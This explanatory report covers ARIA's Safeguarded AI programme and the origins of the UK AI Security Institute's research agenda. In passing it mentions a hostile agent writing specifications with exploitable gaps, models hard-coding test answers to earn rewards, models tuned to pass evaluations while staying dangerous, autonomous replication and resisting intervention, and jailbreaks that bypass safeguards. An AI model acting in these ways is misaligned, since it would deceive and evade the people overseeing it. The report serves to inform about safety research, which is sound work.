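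Dalrymple took the problem into account when choosing applications, looking for fields in which scientists already agree on the main facts, measurements are easy and small differences at the start don't greatly change the result. A power grid is complex, for example, but engineers understand most of its parts. These criteria make a successful demonstration more likely but weaker as evidence about general-purpose AI systems, which people use for tasks that meet none of the criteria.

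Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments. He also accepted that the limited use of formal methods was some evidence of serious difficulties. But he thought past experience was a poor guide, because he expected that within a decade adversaries would be far more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics.

### Harms that resist definition

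It is easy to agree that a grid's frequency should stay above 49.5 hertz, but much harder to define what it would mean for an AI adviser to manipulate someone or for a policy to treat people unfairly. Dalrymple raised this objection himself in the comments on his forum post. People don't have a formal statement of their wishes in mind, and they are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. One could therefore argue that they should skip the specification and judge an AI system's plans directly.

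Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is unreliable, because people disagree with one another and answer the same question differently in different settings. He wanted a conservative specification that rules out some of the worst outcomes and secures a basic minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living, without trying to list everything that people value. He compared it to the law, which has reduced harm over the centuries by clearly prohibiting some bad acts without defining a good life.

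He also thought people could manage very long specifications. Google's programmers maintain several billion lines of code, and by his account at least three people have reviewed every line. AI assistants could help explain a specification, though he warned that their summaries are often untruthful and can't replace understanding.

The comparison with code is only partly reassuring. Programmers find many of their mistakes by running the program, and nobody can do that with a specification meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe. Even the short formula for harm can be wrong. It counts an injury only if the victim would have been safe had the AI system done nothing. A power grid that nobody controls soon fails, so almost no blackout that the AI system caused would count as harm. Engineers could easily correct this by comparing the AI system with the existing controller instead, but they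 would have to notice the mistake first. A proof checker would not detect it, because the proof would be valid.

### The cost of proofs

Chip designers use formal verification more than most engineers do, but they usually apply it to parts of a chip and test the rest with random inputs. One team's computers took 7.5 hours to prove that a circuit divides numbers correctly, even after the team had broken the problem into pieces. Proving things about a large neural network is much harder because it has billions of adjustable numbers and no tidy structure.

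Certificates help when a proof is hard to find but easy to check, but not when even the shortest proof is too long for a computer to read. This can happen if the verifier has to consider every combination of many conditions. Dalrymple therefore proposed checking decisions during operation. A grid controller would then need a proof only for its current situation, though the proof would have to be ready in time. He also planned to train networks to be easy to verify by giving them counterexamples whenever a proof fails.

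Tegmark suggested replacing the neural network with ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described a program that extracts the procedure a trained network has learned and writes it in Python. His team then used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the code correctly adds numbers of any size, including numbers that were not in the training data. He called this "a toy example", and the procedure for addition was already known. The method will be more useful if it can also extract procedures that nobody knows how to write, such as the one a network uses to recognise a pedestrian.

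Some members of the safety community think the difficulty lies elsewhere. When Drexler proposed dividing work between specialised AI systems, one of them objected that if none of the parts is generally intelligent, the whole will be too weak to matter, and if any part is, that part will pose the entire alignment problem. Dalrymple answers that a proof, like a Simplex monitor, makes the system's motives irrelevant, because the verifier rejects any policy that can lead to a forbidden outcome. This depends on the world model and the specification being right.

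### Time and competition

Even if the method works, other developers may not wait for it. Hatfield-Dodds favoured using AI to write verified software but thought it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 post expected AI to surpass humans within five years and worried that even a quicker plan would take too long.

In the thesis, Dalrymple described two players, such as rival countries, who each decide whether to build AI in the usual way or to use only systems with guarantees until the danger has passed. The outcome depends on how long they would have to wait and how much of AI's economic value they could get in the meantime. He estimated that people currently expect a 30-year wait with 3% of the value. He thought a successful programme could change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, and that the true figures might be 10 years and 20%.

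We can use his assumptions to calculate how much value a player would lose by waiting. He discounted future benefits by 5.33% a year, the American interest rate at the time. If AI's benefits would otherwise arrive at a steady rate, a player who receives only 3% of them during a 30-year wait keeps about 23% of their total discounted value. If the wait is 13 years and the player receives 6% during it, the share rises to about 54%.

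In Dalrymple's model, both players prefer to race at 23%, whatever the other does. At 54%, each prefers the safe route as long as the other takes it too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each hunter still has to trust the other, because anyone who expects to hunt alone will go after the hare. The model also has only two players, but several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, and one of them could be enough to start a race.

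Tegmark proposed that governments make it illegal to build human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell a drug without evidence of its risks. Such a law could protect careful developers from careless competitors in the same country, but protecting them from foreign competitors would require an international agreement.

ARIA later narrowed the programme to mathematical tools and cybersecurity, citing the rapid advance of the most capable AI models.

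## How has Safeguarded AI changed since its launch, and what has it produced?

For its first Safeguarded AI grants, ARIA offered £3.5 million for mathematical theory and selected 22 projects. The teams had to define a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA wanted them to write one definition together, about as long as a dissertation.

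Universities led 16 of the projects, including three led by Oxford. Many of the titles refer to category theory, probability or the theory of programming languages. The clearest link to the AI safety community on the list is the grant to Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism. Although a member of that community had set the research question, ARIA mostly funded people from older academic fields. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least seven of the projects, including Kosoy's, had closed by September 2026, and at least 11 were still active. A closed project may have finished on schedule or ended early.

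ARIA then funded nine teams to work on applications in a first phase. Two of the projects had leaders at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA planned a second competition for teams that wanted to use the tools in physical industries.

Between February and April 2025, ARIA also invited software developers to bid for £14.2 million, which it expected to divide among three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams would build software for storing models and checking proofs, and the interfaces for using it. ARIA still gave the gatekeeper as the programme's goal in the call.

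### The £18 million competition

ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, for machine learning work at one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. This was the programme's largest single grant. In the competition's first phase, ARIA paid up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months. ARIA (2025) then opened the second phase to everyone, including teams without first-phase funding, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

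Nobody won the money, because ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably reject every applicant. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple hadn't realised he could, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

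The episode shows how freely an ARIA director can change an agenda. NSF had published the rules for both of its rounds in one document. At ARIA, after a few conversations, four people ended a competition worth about as much as NSF's whole programme. Acting quickly saved public money if Dalrymple was right that the grant had lost its value. But the first-phase teams had spent months planning an organisation that ARIA would never fund, and any team preparing a bid without first-phase money had paid for the work itself.

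ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme. In the second programme thesis, Ammann wrote that the agency had moved the money to the tools for modelling and proof.

### ARIA's reasons

Dalrymple had designed the machine learning work to give AI systems skills they lacked in 2024, such as writing world models and searching for proofs. By late 2025 he expected AI companies to develop many of these skills soon without ARIA's help. He said every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He also cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need.

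METR's results are indirect evidence because they mostly concern ordinary software tasks. A 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA later cited, is closer to what Dalrymple needed. The researchers gave general-purpose models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs that met them, with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified software. These results support Dalrymple's forecast, at least for software, but the researchers supplied the specifications, so the benchmark can't show whether a model could write a good one or describe a power grid accurately.

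Relying on AI companies also gives up some of the control Dalrymple had wanted. The non-profit was to keep most of its work secret to prevent misuse, but companies that develop the same skills will decide for themselves what to publish.

ARIA will publish its tools openly, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train new models. He expects both ARIA and the companies to benefit. A model rewarded for writing a sorting program that passes 100 tests could earn the reward with a program that just stores the 100 answers. A proof checker would reject that program, because the proof has to cover every possible list. A model trained with the checker would be better at proving things with ARIA's tools. It might also be better at programming in general, which people who worry about speeding up dangerous AI could see as a drawback.

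ARIA later gave two more reasons for changing course, which are more damaging to the original plan than the earlier ones. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In Dalrymple's model of an AI race, the safe route was attractive to a player only if the others took it too.

The other reason was that the applications teams' work would have been most useful if companies had kept their riskiest models off the open market. The teams were supposed to show a way of offering powerful AI that was much less risky than an open-ended chatbot service. In early 2026, ARIA said that progress had ruled out the possibility that such models would not become openly available. Faster progress in AI makes a gatekeeper easier to build, but a gatekeeper does little to reduce the danger if anyone can use a similar model without one.

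ARIA therefore cancelled the second competition for physical industries. It let the nine existing projects run to their planned end dates and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

### A change of director

Ammann replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director in early 2026, probably between February and April, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), published on 30 April, describes the handover as recent. ARIA said the change was Dalrymple's decision. Its directors usually serve three years, which can be extended by two, and he had served almost three.

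Control of the agenda therefore passed from one member of the AI safety community to another. When Ammann first joined ARIA, she wrote on LessWrong that she hadn't considered leaving PIBBSS, the research organisation she ran, until Dalrymple encouraged her to apply.

Fisher had previously led DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017 and used formal verification to protect vehicles from hackers. Its teams built flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including software for a manned helicopter.

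HACMS became the main precedent for Safeguarded AI's new direction. Dalrymple cited it in November 2025, after ARIA had chosen Fisher but before she started. Her appointment may have drawn his attention to HACMS, but he could easily have known about it already, because it is one of the best-known successes of formal verification.

### The second thesis

Ammann's thesis, published in May 2026, addresses a different problem, which is that AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it. She expects the same to happen in science and engineering. She wants to make formal verification faster and extend it to larger and more varied systems so that checking can keep up.

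| | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that gatekeepers work and build support for requiring them | Make society more resilient with verified software, hardware and infrastructure |
| Theory | A language for world models, specifications and certificates | Kept, with a wider range of uses |
| Infrastructure | Software to store models and check proofs | Kept, but redesigned for large numbers of AI agents |
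| Interaction | Interfaces for experts who aren't mathematicians | Kept, with more emphasis on supervising fast AI research |
| Socio-technical work | Ways for stakeholders to agree on risks | Kept, with added work on trust between organisations |
| Machine learning | One secure institution adapts the best AI models | Dropped |
| Applications | Power grids, clinical trials and similar fields | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |

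Ammann also renumbered the programme's parts. "Technical Area 2" used to mean machine learning but now means applications. The four kinds of work marked "kept" in the table make up Technical Area 1, "Tooling".

Ammann models the theory on relational databases. In 1970 Edgar Codd proposed a general way of organising data, and others built the language SQL on it. Ammann wants an equally general foundation for uncertain knowledge, so that an epidemiologist and an electrical engineer can combine their models while keeping their own notations. She expects AI agents to be its heaviest users. Specifications can still limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI system did nothing.

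The infrastructure work aims to let many agents change a large model at once without breaking it. In an invented example, a model of a power grid has 55 gigawatts of capacity, a maximum demand of 48, and a rule that demand must never exceed capacity. One agent raises the maximum demand to 52 gigawatts after studying new data. Another removes a 5-gigawatt power station that is about to close, which reduces capacity to 50. Either change alone would obey the rule, but together they put maximum demand 2 gigawatts above capacity.

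Software that merges text files could accept both changes, because they affect different lines. Ammann wants a database that checks the combination against the model's rules, rejects it and identifies the broken rule. The database would also reject any theorem without a valid proof. It would not have to recheck everything when an agent adds a fact.

As proofs become easier to produce, people will need to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions behind them, because a proof checker can't verify that these are right. The interaction teams are therefore meant to develop tools that point out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann also asks for "scalable oversight", by which she means helping people follow and direct a research process that moves far faster than they are used to.

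The socio-technical teams also have a new problem, because a company might want a regulator to accept a proof about its software without seeing the code. Zero-knowledge proofs, a technique from cryptography, can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The regulator would also need evidence that the proof applies to the version of the software the company sells.

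### What remains of the original guarantee

Dalrymple had wanted to control what a powerful AI system could do, but under the second thesis, the guarantee mainly covers what the system makes. Suppose an AI agent writes a firewall and proves that it blocks every connection not on an approved list. People can trust the firewall without trusting the agent, as long as the specification and assumptions are right. But the proof doesn't restrict what the agent does in other tasks, such as helping someone with a cyberattack.

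Ammann's possible applications still include a version of the earlier design, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together meet a specification, much like the battery controller described above. She also keeps energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as later targets. None of these applications would give a general guarantee for a frontier AI model. ARIA also no longer expects a demonstration to persuade governments or companies to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

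Ammann is also more open about relying on AI systems that behave reasonably well. She acknowledges that even with proof checking, the benefits will depend on how aligned and reliable the systems are, and she asks whether it is safe to assume that leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". Agents will help to write and explain specifications as well as find proofs, so a hostile agent could suggest a specification with a gap it can exploit, then correctly prove that its program meets that specification.

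### The cybersecurity projects

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity projects. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" between £2.5 million and £3.5 million each to build software with proven security properties. A separate "red team" would get £2 million to £3 million to attack that software.

Verified software has been rare because proofs take so much work to write. Verifying 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. ARIA hopes AI will do most of this work, because proofs are slow to find but quick to check.

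AI has also made the problem more urgent. ARIA's examples include Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to find and fix every important flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Ammann adds in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that defenders often take a long time to install a fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

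The argument applies only to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", attacks that exploit a program's unintended behaviour. The term excludes tricking employees into revealing passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers' software. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave most of that cost in place.

Proven software can also have the wrong specification. Ammann describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team proved that compressing and then decompressing any file returns the original. This property is important, but a program that left every file unchanged would have it too. The library also needs separate specifications for making files smaller, so that it is useful, and for handling corrupted files safely, so that it is secure.

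ARIA tries to catch such gaps through repeated attacks, in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. The red team, which can see the code and proofs throughout, then spends one week trying to break it. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and agrees on the next target with ARIA. A project running from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 could complete eight cycles. ARIA expected teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6 million over eight cycles, around half of a typical grant.

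By mid-October 2026 ARIA had announced eight projects, and it later put total funding at £22 million, £2 million more than it had first offered. The projects' aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The containment work comes closest to the programme's original purpose. For instance, a team might prove that an agent can't escape the restricted environment it runs in. That would be a guarantee about a frontier AI system, but a narrow one, since the agent could still give its users harmful advice.

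ARIA kept accepting proposals from more blue teams, with a cut-off of 31 October 2026 for the next batch, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. If the first projects started on time, their first cycle ended in late October. In early December ARIA was still describing the projects' aims and had announced no results.

The published sums are hard to reconcile. ARIA offered £3.5 million in the theory call and £14.2 million in the software call. Together with the £18 million it moved to tooling and the £22 million for cybersecurity, that makes £57.7 million, which leaves only £1.3 million of the £59 million budget for the nine applications teams, the socio-technical research and the first phase of the cancelled competition. ARIA may have spent less than it offered in some calls, or some of the £18 million may have gone to cybersecurity.

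### Papers, tools and industrial tests

About two years after work began, the theorists' main product was still a plan. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that the programme aimed to deliver a reference definition of the common language. Individual teams have published parts of the mathematics.

One example is *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the theory projects. A Lyapunov function assigns every state of a system a number that falls as the system runs and reaches zero only where engineers want the system to settle. Finding one for a whole power grid is very hard. Capucci and Myers study how to build one by combining functions for the grid's parts, where the proof for each part relies on assumptions about the others.

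A simple case shows why this can work. Let *x* and *y* measure how far two neighbouring regions of a grid are from their normal state. Suppose that, at each step, the new value of *x* is at most 0.5*x* + 0.2*y*, and the new *y* is at most 0.5*y* + 0.2*x*. If both start at 1 or less, neither can exceed 0.7 after one step, because 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the larger value shrinks by at least 30% each time. That larger value is a Lyapunov function for both regions together, and engineers can find it without modelling the whole grid. Real regions affect each other in more complicated ways, and a theorem about combining regions doesn't provide accurate models of them.

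Other theory teams work on neural certificates. A neural network learns a function that would prove a system safe, and a conventional program then checks that it does. Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham and three colleagues used this method in *Neural Model Checking* (2024) to verify computer hardware. It outperformed existing academic and commercial tools on a set of standard designs.

This is a tested result, but ARIA probably can't take much credit for it, because the paper came out in the year the programme began. Giacobbe and Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who leads another theory project, had already published work on neural Lyapunov functions in 2021. ARIA's money may have helped them go further or faster.

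CatColab, a tool from the Topos Institute that is already usable, lets several people build a formal model together. It is designed to make models from different fields compatible, which is one of the programme's aims. Describing a system in CatColab does not by itself guarantee that the system is safe. A related organisation, Topos Research UK, has one of the theory grants. Ammann lists CatColab among works that "motivate, ground, or extend" the programme's thinking, but this doesn't establish whether ARIA paid for it.

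The best-documented industrial project concerns the supply of medicines. SAILS, a team led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, then identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. ARIA says the team is now working with companies to build and test systems that could cut costs and deliver more medicines on time. This is useful preparation, but ARIA has not reported any savings or said that a verified controller is running a supply chain.

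Dalrymple's promised demonstration in a field such as electricity or clinical trials therefore hasn't happened yet, and the competition that was supposed to lead to it no longer exists. Ammann has raised the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, but the programme is due to end that December.

Most public information about the programme's progress comes from ARIA and its staff. Outside scrutiny has focused mainly on the agency's spending. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers questioned whether grants to American companies and investors benefit Britain. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK. The investigation did not test whether Safeguarded AI's methods work.

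## Who set the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute?

Ministers, security officials, AI companies and a small group of researchers all helped set the AI Security Institute's agenda, whereas ARIA put one director in charge of Safeguarded AI. They settled most of the agenda between April 2023 and February 2024. At the start of that period, the government planned to spend the money on something else.

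On 24 April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the money would be spent on infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services expected within six months. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one for COVID-19 vaccines. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised to prioritise safety and reliability, but mainly so that people and businesses would trust AI enough to use it.

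By June the taskforce's emphasis had moved to safety research, which the UK government made a key focus for the months before an international summit that autumn when it named Ian Hogarth as chair. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which took over only the research and the testing of models. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the department kept the taskforce's other work, on public-sector uses of AI and national capability. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government still counted the taskforce's whole £100 million when it claimed that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country.

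### Why ministers turned to safety

In the same founding paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Its release helps to explain why the government wanted a taskforce, but not why the taskforce changed direction. In March 2023, about four months after the release, the government published a white paper on AI that included only a few words on existential risk.

A meeting at 10 Downing Street in May probably did more to set the agenda. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. After some polite talk about the economy, he surprised them by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their models before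 release.

The declaration sounds like the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which was published on 30 May. But TIME dates the meeting to about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June, which would put it before the statement's publication. Sunak may have known about the statement in advance, or TIME's two informants may have conflated two conversations. If he did ask the question, the AI safety community had supplied the text that worried him, and the heads of three companies had given it weight by signing.

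The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute back to this meeting, but the taskforce already existed by then, so the meeting is better described as giving it a new purpose. Sunak also had political reasons. The Institute for Government thought the energy he put into the summit suggested he was partly thinking of his legacy.

The taskforce opened the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Just before the summit, the government had published a discussion paper on AI risk that included previously classified information, so the intelligence services had also contributed to the public case. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on the risks, and leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models.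 On the second day Sunak launched the institute, with Google DeepMind, the United States and Singapore among its announced partners, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

### Advisers and researchers

The Frontier AI Taskforce listed seven initial members of its advisory board, three of whom worked in national security: the director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The board's two AI researchers were Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano had close ties to AI safety philanthropy. Byline Times (2023) reported that he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and that its former executive director, Holden Karnofsky, advised Christiano's research centre.

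The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, an investor who also chaired ARIA. He had advised ministers on the taskforce while they looked for a chair, and he represented Sunak in preparing the summit.

Hogarth had founded the concert website Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. To avoid conflicts of interest, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

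Hogarth did his first hiring with Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only frontier AI researcher already in the department. Rajkumar had paused his doctorate to join when Donelan recruited him in April 2023. Hogarth credited him with a material influence on the government's investments in frontier AI safety. David Krueger, who led a research group on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge, helped to scope the research programme before the summit. His is the closest publicly documented role to drafting the agenda, but no public record identifies who drafted it.

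Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury joined in October 2023. Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, came to work on social harms. By February 2024 Krueger had returned to academia and advocacy, and Chowdhury had stepped back, partly to focus on other projects.

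In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced their successors. Geoffrey Irving became a research director alongside Yarin Gal. Irving is best known for "debate", a proposal for scalable oversight in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. He had led alignment teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so he belonged to both the AI safety community and industry. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, took charge of research on societal impacts.

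Government salaries influenced who applied. Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's second report that it couldn't match company salaries and would have to "compete on mission". He also thanked AI researchers outside government for urging people in their networks to join. An employer that recruits this way mostly attracts people who already believe in the mission. In 2023 many of the researchers who thought advanced AI was urgently dangerous belonged to the AI safety community, so that community would have had an advantage in recruitment even if nobody in government had favoured it.

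The Frontier AI Taskforce's outside partners were more mixed. Four of the 11 it had by the end of October 2023 came from the AI safety community: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The others included the think tank RAND, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the British AI company Faculty and the security firm Trail of Bits. Another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, lent its two founders to develop tests of social effects. The number of partners had passed 20 by February 2024.

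### What the companies allowed

AI companies affected the agenda through the access they gave. They had promised Sunak "early or priority access" to their models without agreeing on what that meant. According to TIME, British officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The companies refused because other governments would have asked for the same and because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft. Officials dropped the request after finding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

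Testing a model on its maker's computers raised another problem, because a company whose employees could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them while it still behaved dangerously elsewhere. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They can ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives expert advice on experiments with one virus can generally do so with another.

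These terms favoured research on what models do over research on how they work inside. Hogarth had included interpretability in his first plans and wanted government researchers to have the computing power for it. But in January 2025 the institute still lacked the equipment, expertise and access to examine the weights of the most advanced models for dangers. Irving told TIME that the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if its research came to need them.

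### Where the main lines of research came from

In November 2023, the UK government gave the institute four priorities for testing: capabilities that could help someone cause harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

The interest in loss of control very probably came from the AI safety community. ARC Evals had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning roughly that a model could copy itself to other computers and cope with attempts to stop it. Two months after the taskforce announced its partnership with ARC Evals, the government's list of dangerous abilities included deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. The last two are an unusual pair to list together, and ARC Evals had already paired them.

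The idea of testing whether AI models can help with weapons and cyberattacks had at least two sources. Members of the AI safety community had worried about engineered pandemics for years, but so had defence ministries, and GCHQ already knew about hacking. The government argued that only a state could run some of these tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. By February 2024 the institute had narrowed its work on misuse to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. That work no longer included persuasion and disinformation, which ministers had put in the same category in November 2023.

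Safeguards testing comes from computer security. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, much as researchers in DARPA's GARD programme looked for inputs that fooled an image classifier.

Safety cases have an even older origin. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme called them "assurance cases", and British regulators have long required them from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In a safety case, an AI company might argue that it can safely release a chatbot because the chatbot cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The company would need to support this with test results and with reasons to think that the testers had brought out the model's full abilities.

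In November 2023 the government proposed research on why evaluators underestimate what AI systems can do. One remedy is to build better agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in stages. By May 2024 the institute's own agents ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants.

Research on society drew mostly on people who studied existing harms. The founding paper listed the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute among the groups whose work the new body would build on. Societal resilience, the study of how well a society can cope with AI once people use it widely, became a programme of its own in May 2024. Hogarth's reason was that many dangers depend on where and how people deploy a model, so tests of the model alone will miss them. Much of the programme's money went to outside researchers as grants.

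Alignment seems to have been added later. In 2023, the government gave examples of research into safer systems, with topics such as personalised assistants that trap users in filter bubbles and the effects of training models on AI-generated data. The AI Security Institute now lists alignment and control among its main research areas. Irving had worked on alignment for years before he joined, and the timing suggests that he brought the subject with him. By November 2026 the institute no longer listed him among its leaders, but it still listed both areas, so they had become an established part of its work.

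This empirical approach appealed to some people who disagreed with the AI safety community. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a sceptic of catastrophic risk, hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field he considered full of wild speculation.

### The change of name

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Kyle's examples of these risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

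According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, the institute would gain a new team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office, and would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change" (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Hogarth went further, telling the press that the focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). His claim contradicts the founding paper, in which ministers promised tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and proposed tools for finding bias in training data. They also defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the public from people who use AI.

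But the institute had begun to narrow its work a year before it was renamed. Hogarth's list of testing areas in February 2024 still had a heading for societal impacts but did not mention bias. Its first published results, in May, covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not social harms. Chowdhury, who had specialised in such harms, had already left. Kyle's announcement therefore formalised a choice that the institute's leaders had already largely made.

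Researchers who study fairness lost most from the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the loss of attention to bias, and the AI Now Institute warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the most advanced models introduce their own security weaknesses into defence. The AI safety community lost little, since loss of control, deception and alignment stayed in the remit, though none of them appeared among Kyle's examples.

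The institute later moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 the new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Institute for Government describes a three-way split in which responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now places the institute in the Cabinet Office. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would contain a UK AI Taskforce to look for opportunities for growth. That job is similar to the one the government gave its first AI taskforce in April 2023, but the new taskforce is separate from the institute.

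### Money and staff

| Date | Government funding | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million announced to start the taskforce | One researcher |
| September 2023 | | A team with more than 50 years' experience in total |
| October 2023 | | 150 years' experience |
| November 2023 | 2024–25 level promised each year to 2030, if still needed | |
| February 2024 | | 23 technical researchers, with 168 years' experience |
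| May 2024 | | More than 30 technical researchers |
| November 2026 | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff |

The £100 million was a starting sum that would last about 18 months at £66 million a year. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so the annual figure understates its resources.

Hogarth at first measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. He presented this as a way for the taskforce to hold itself accountable. The measure favoured hiring from AI companies and established machine learning groups over hiring specialists in fields such as discrimination law or public health, whose experience would not have counted.

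In February 2024 he hoped to have 50 to 60 technical staff by the end of the year. The leadership has since changed, and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, is now the director. Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, is vice-chair. Summerfield leads research jointly with Pawan Mudigonda, who came from Google DeepMind.

### Tests, tools and trends

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people who knew about the Gemini test told TIME that the institute found no significant new risks. In a joint test with its American counterpart, the institute found that a version of Claude was better than any earlier model at software tasks that might speed up AI research. The testers could also routinely bypass that model's safeguards.

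In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run such tests, free for anyone to use. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. Groups that use the same software can repeat one another's tests more easily. TIME found that Inspect had become popular with businesses and other governments. Hogarth announced the release in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), along with results showing that even basic jailbreaks worked on the publicly available models his staff had tried.

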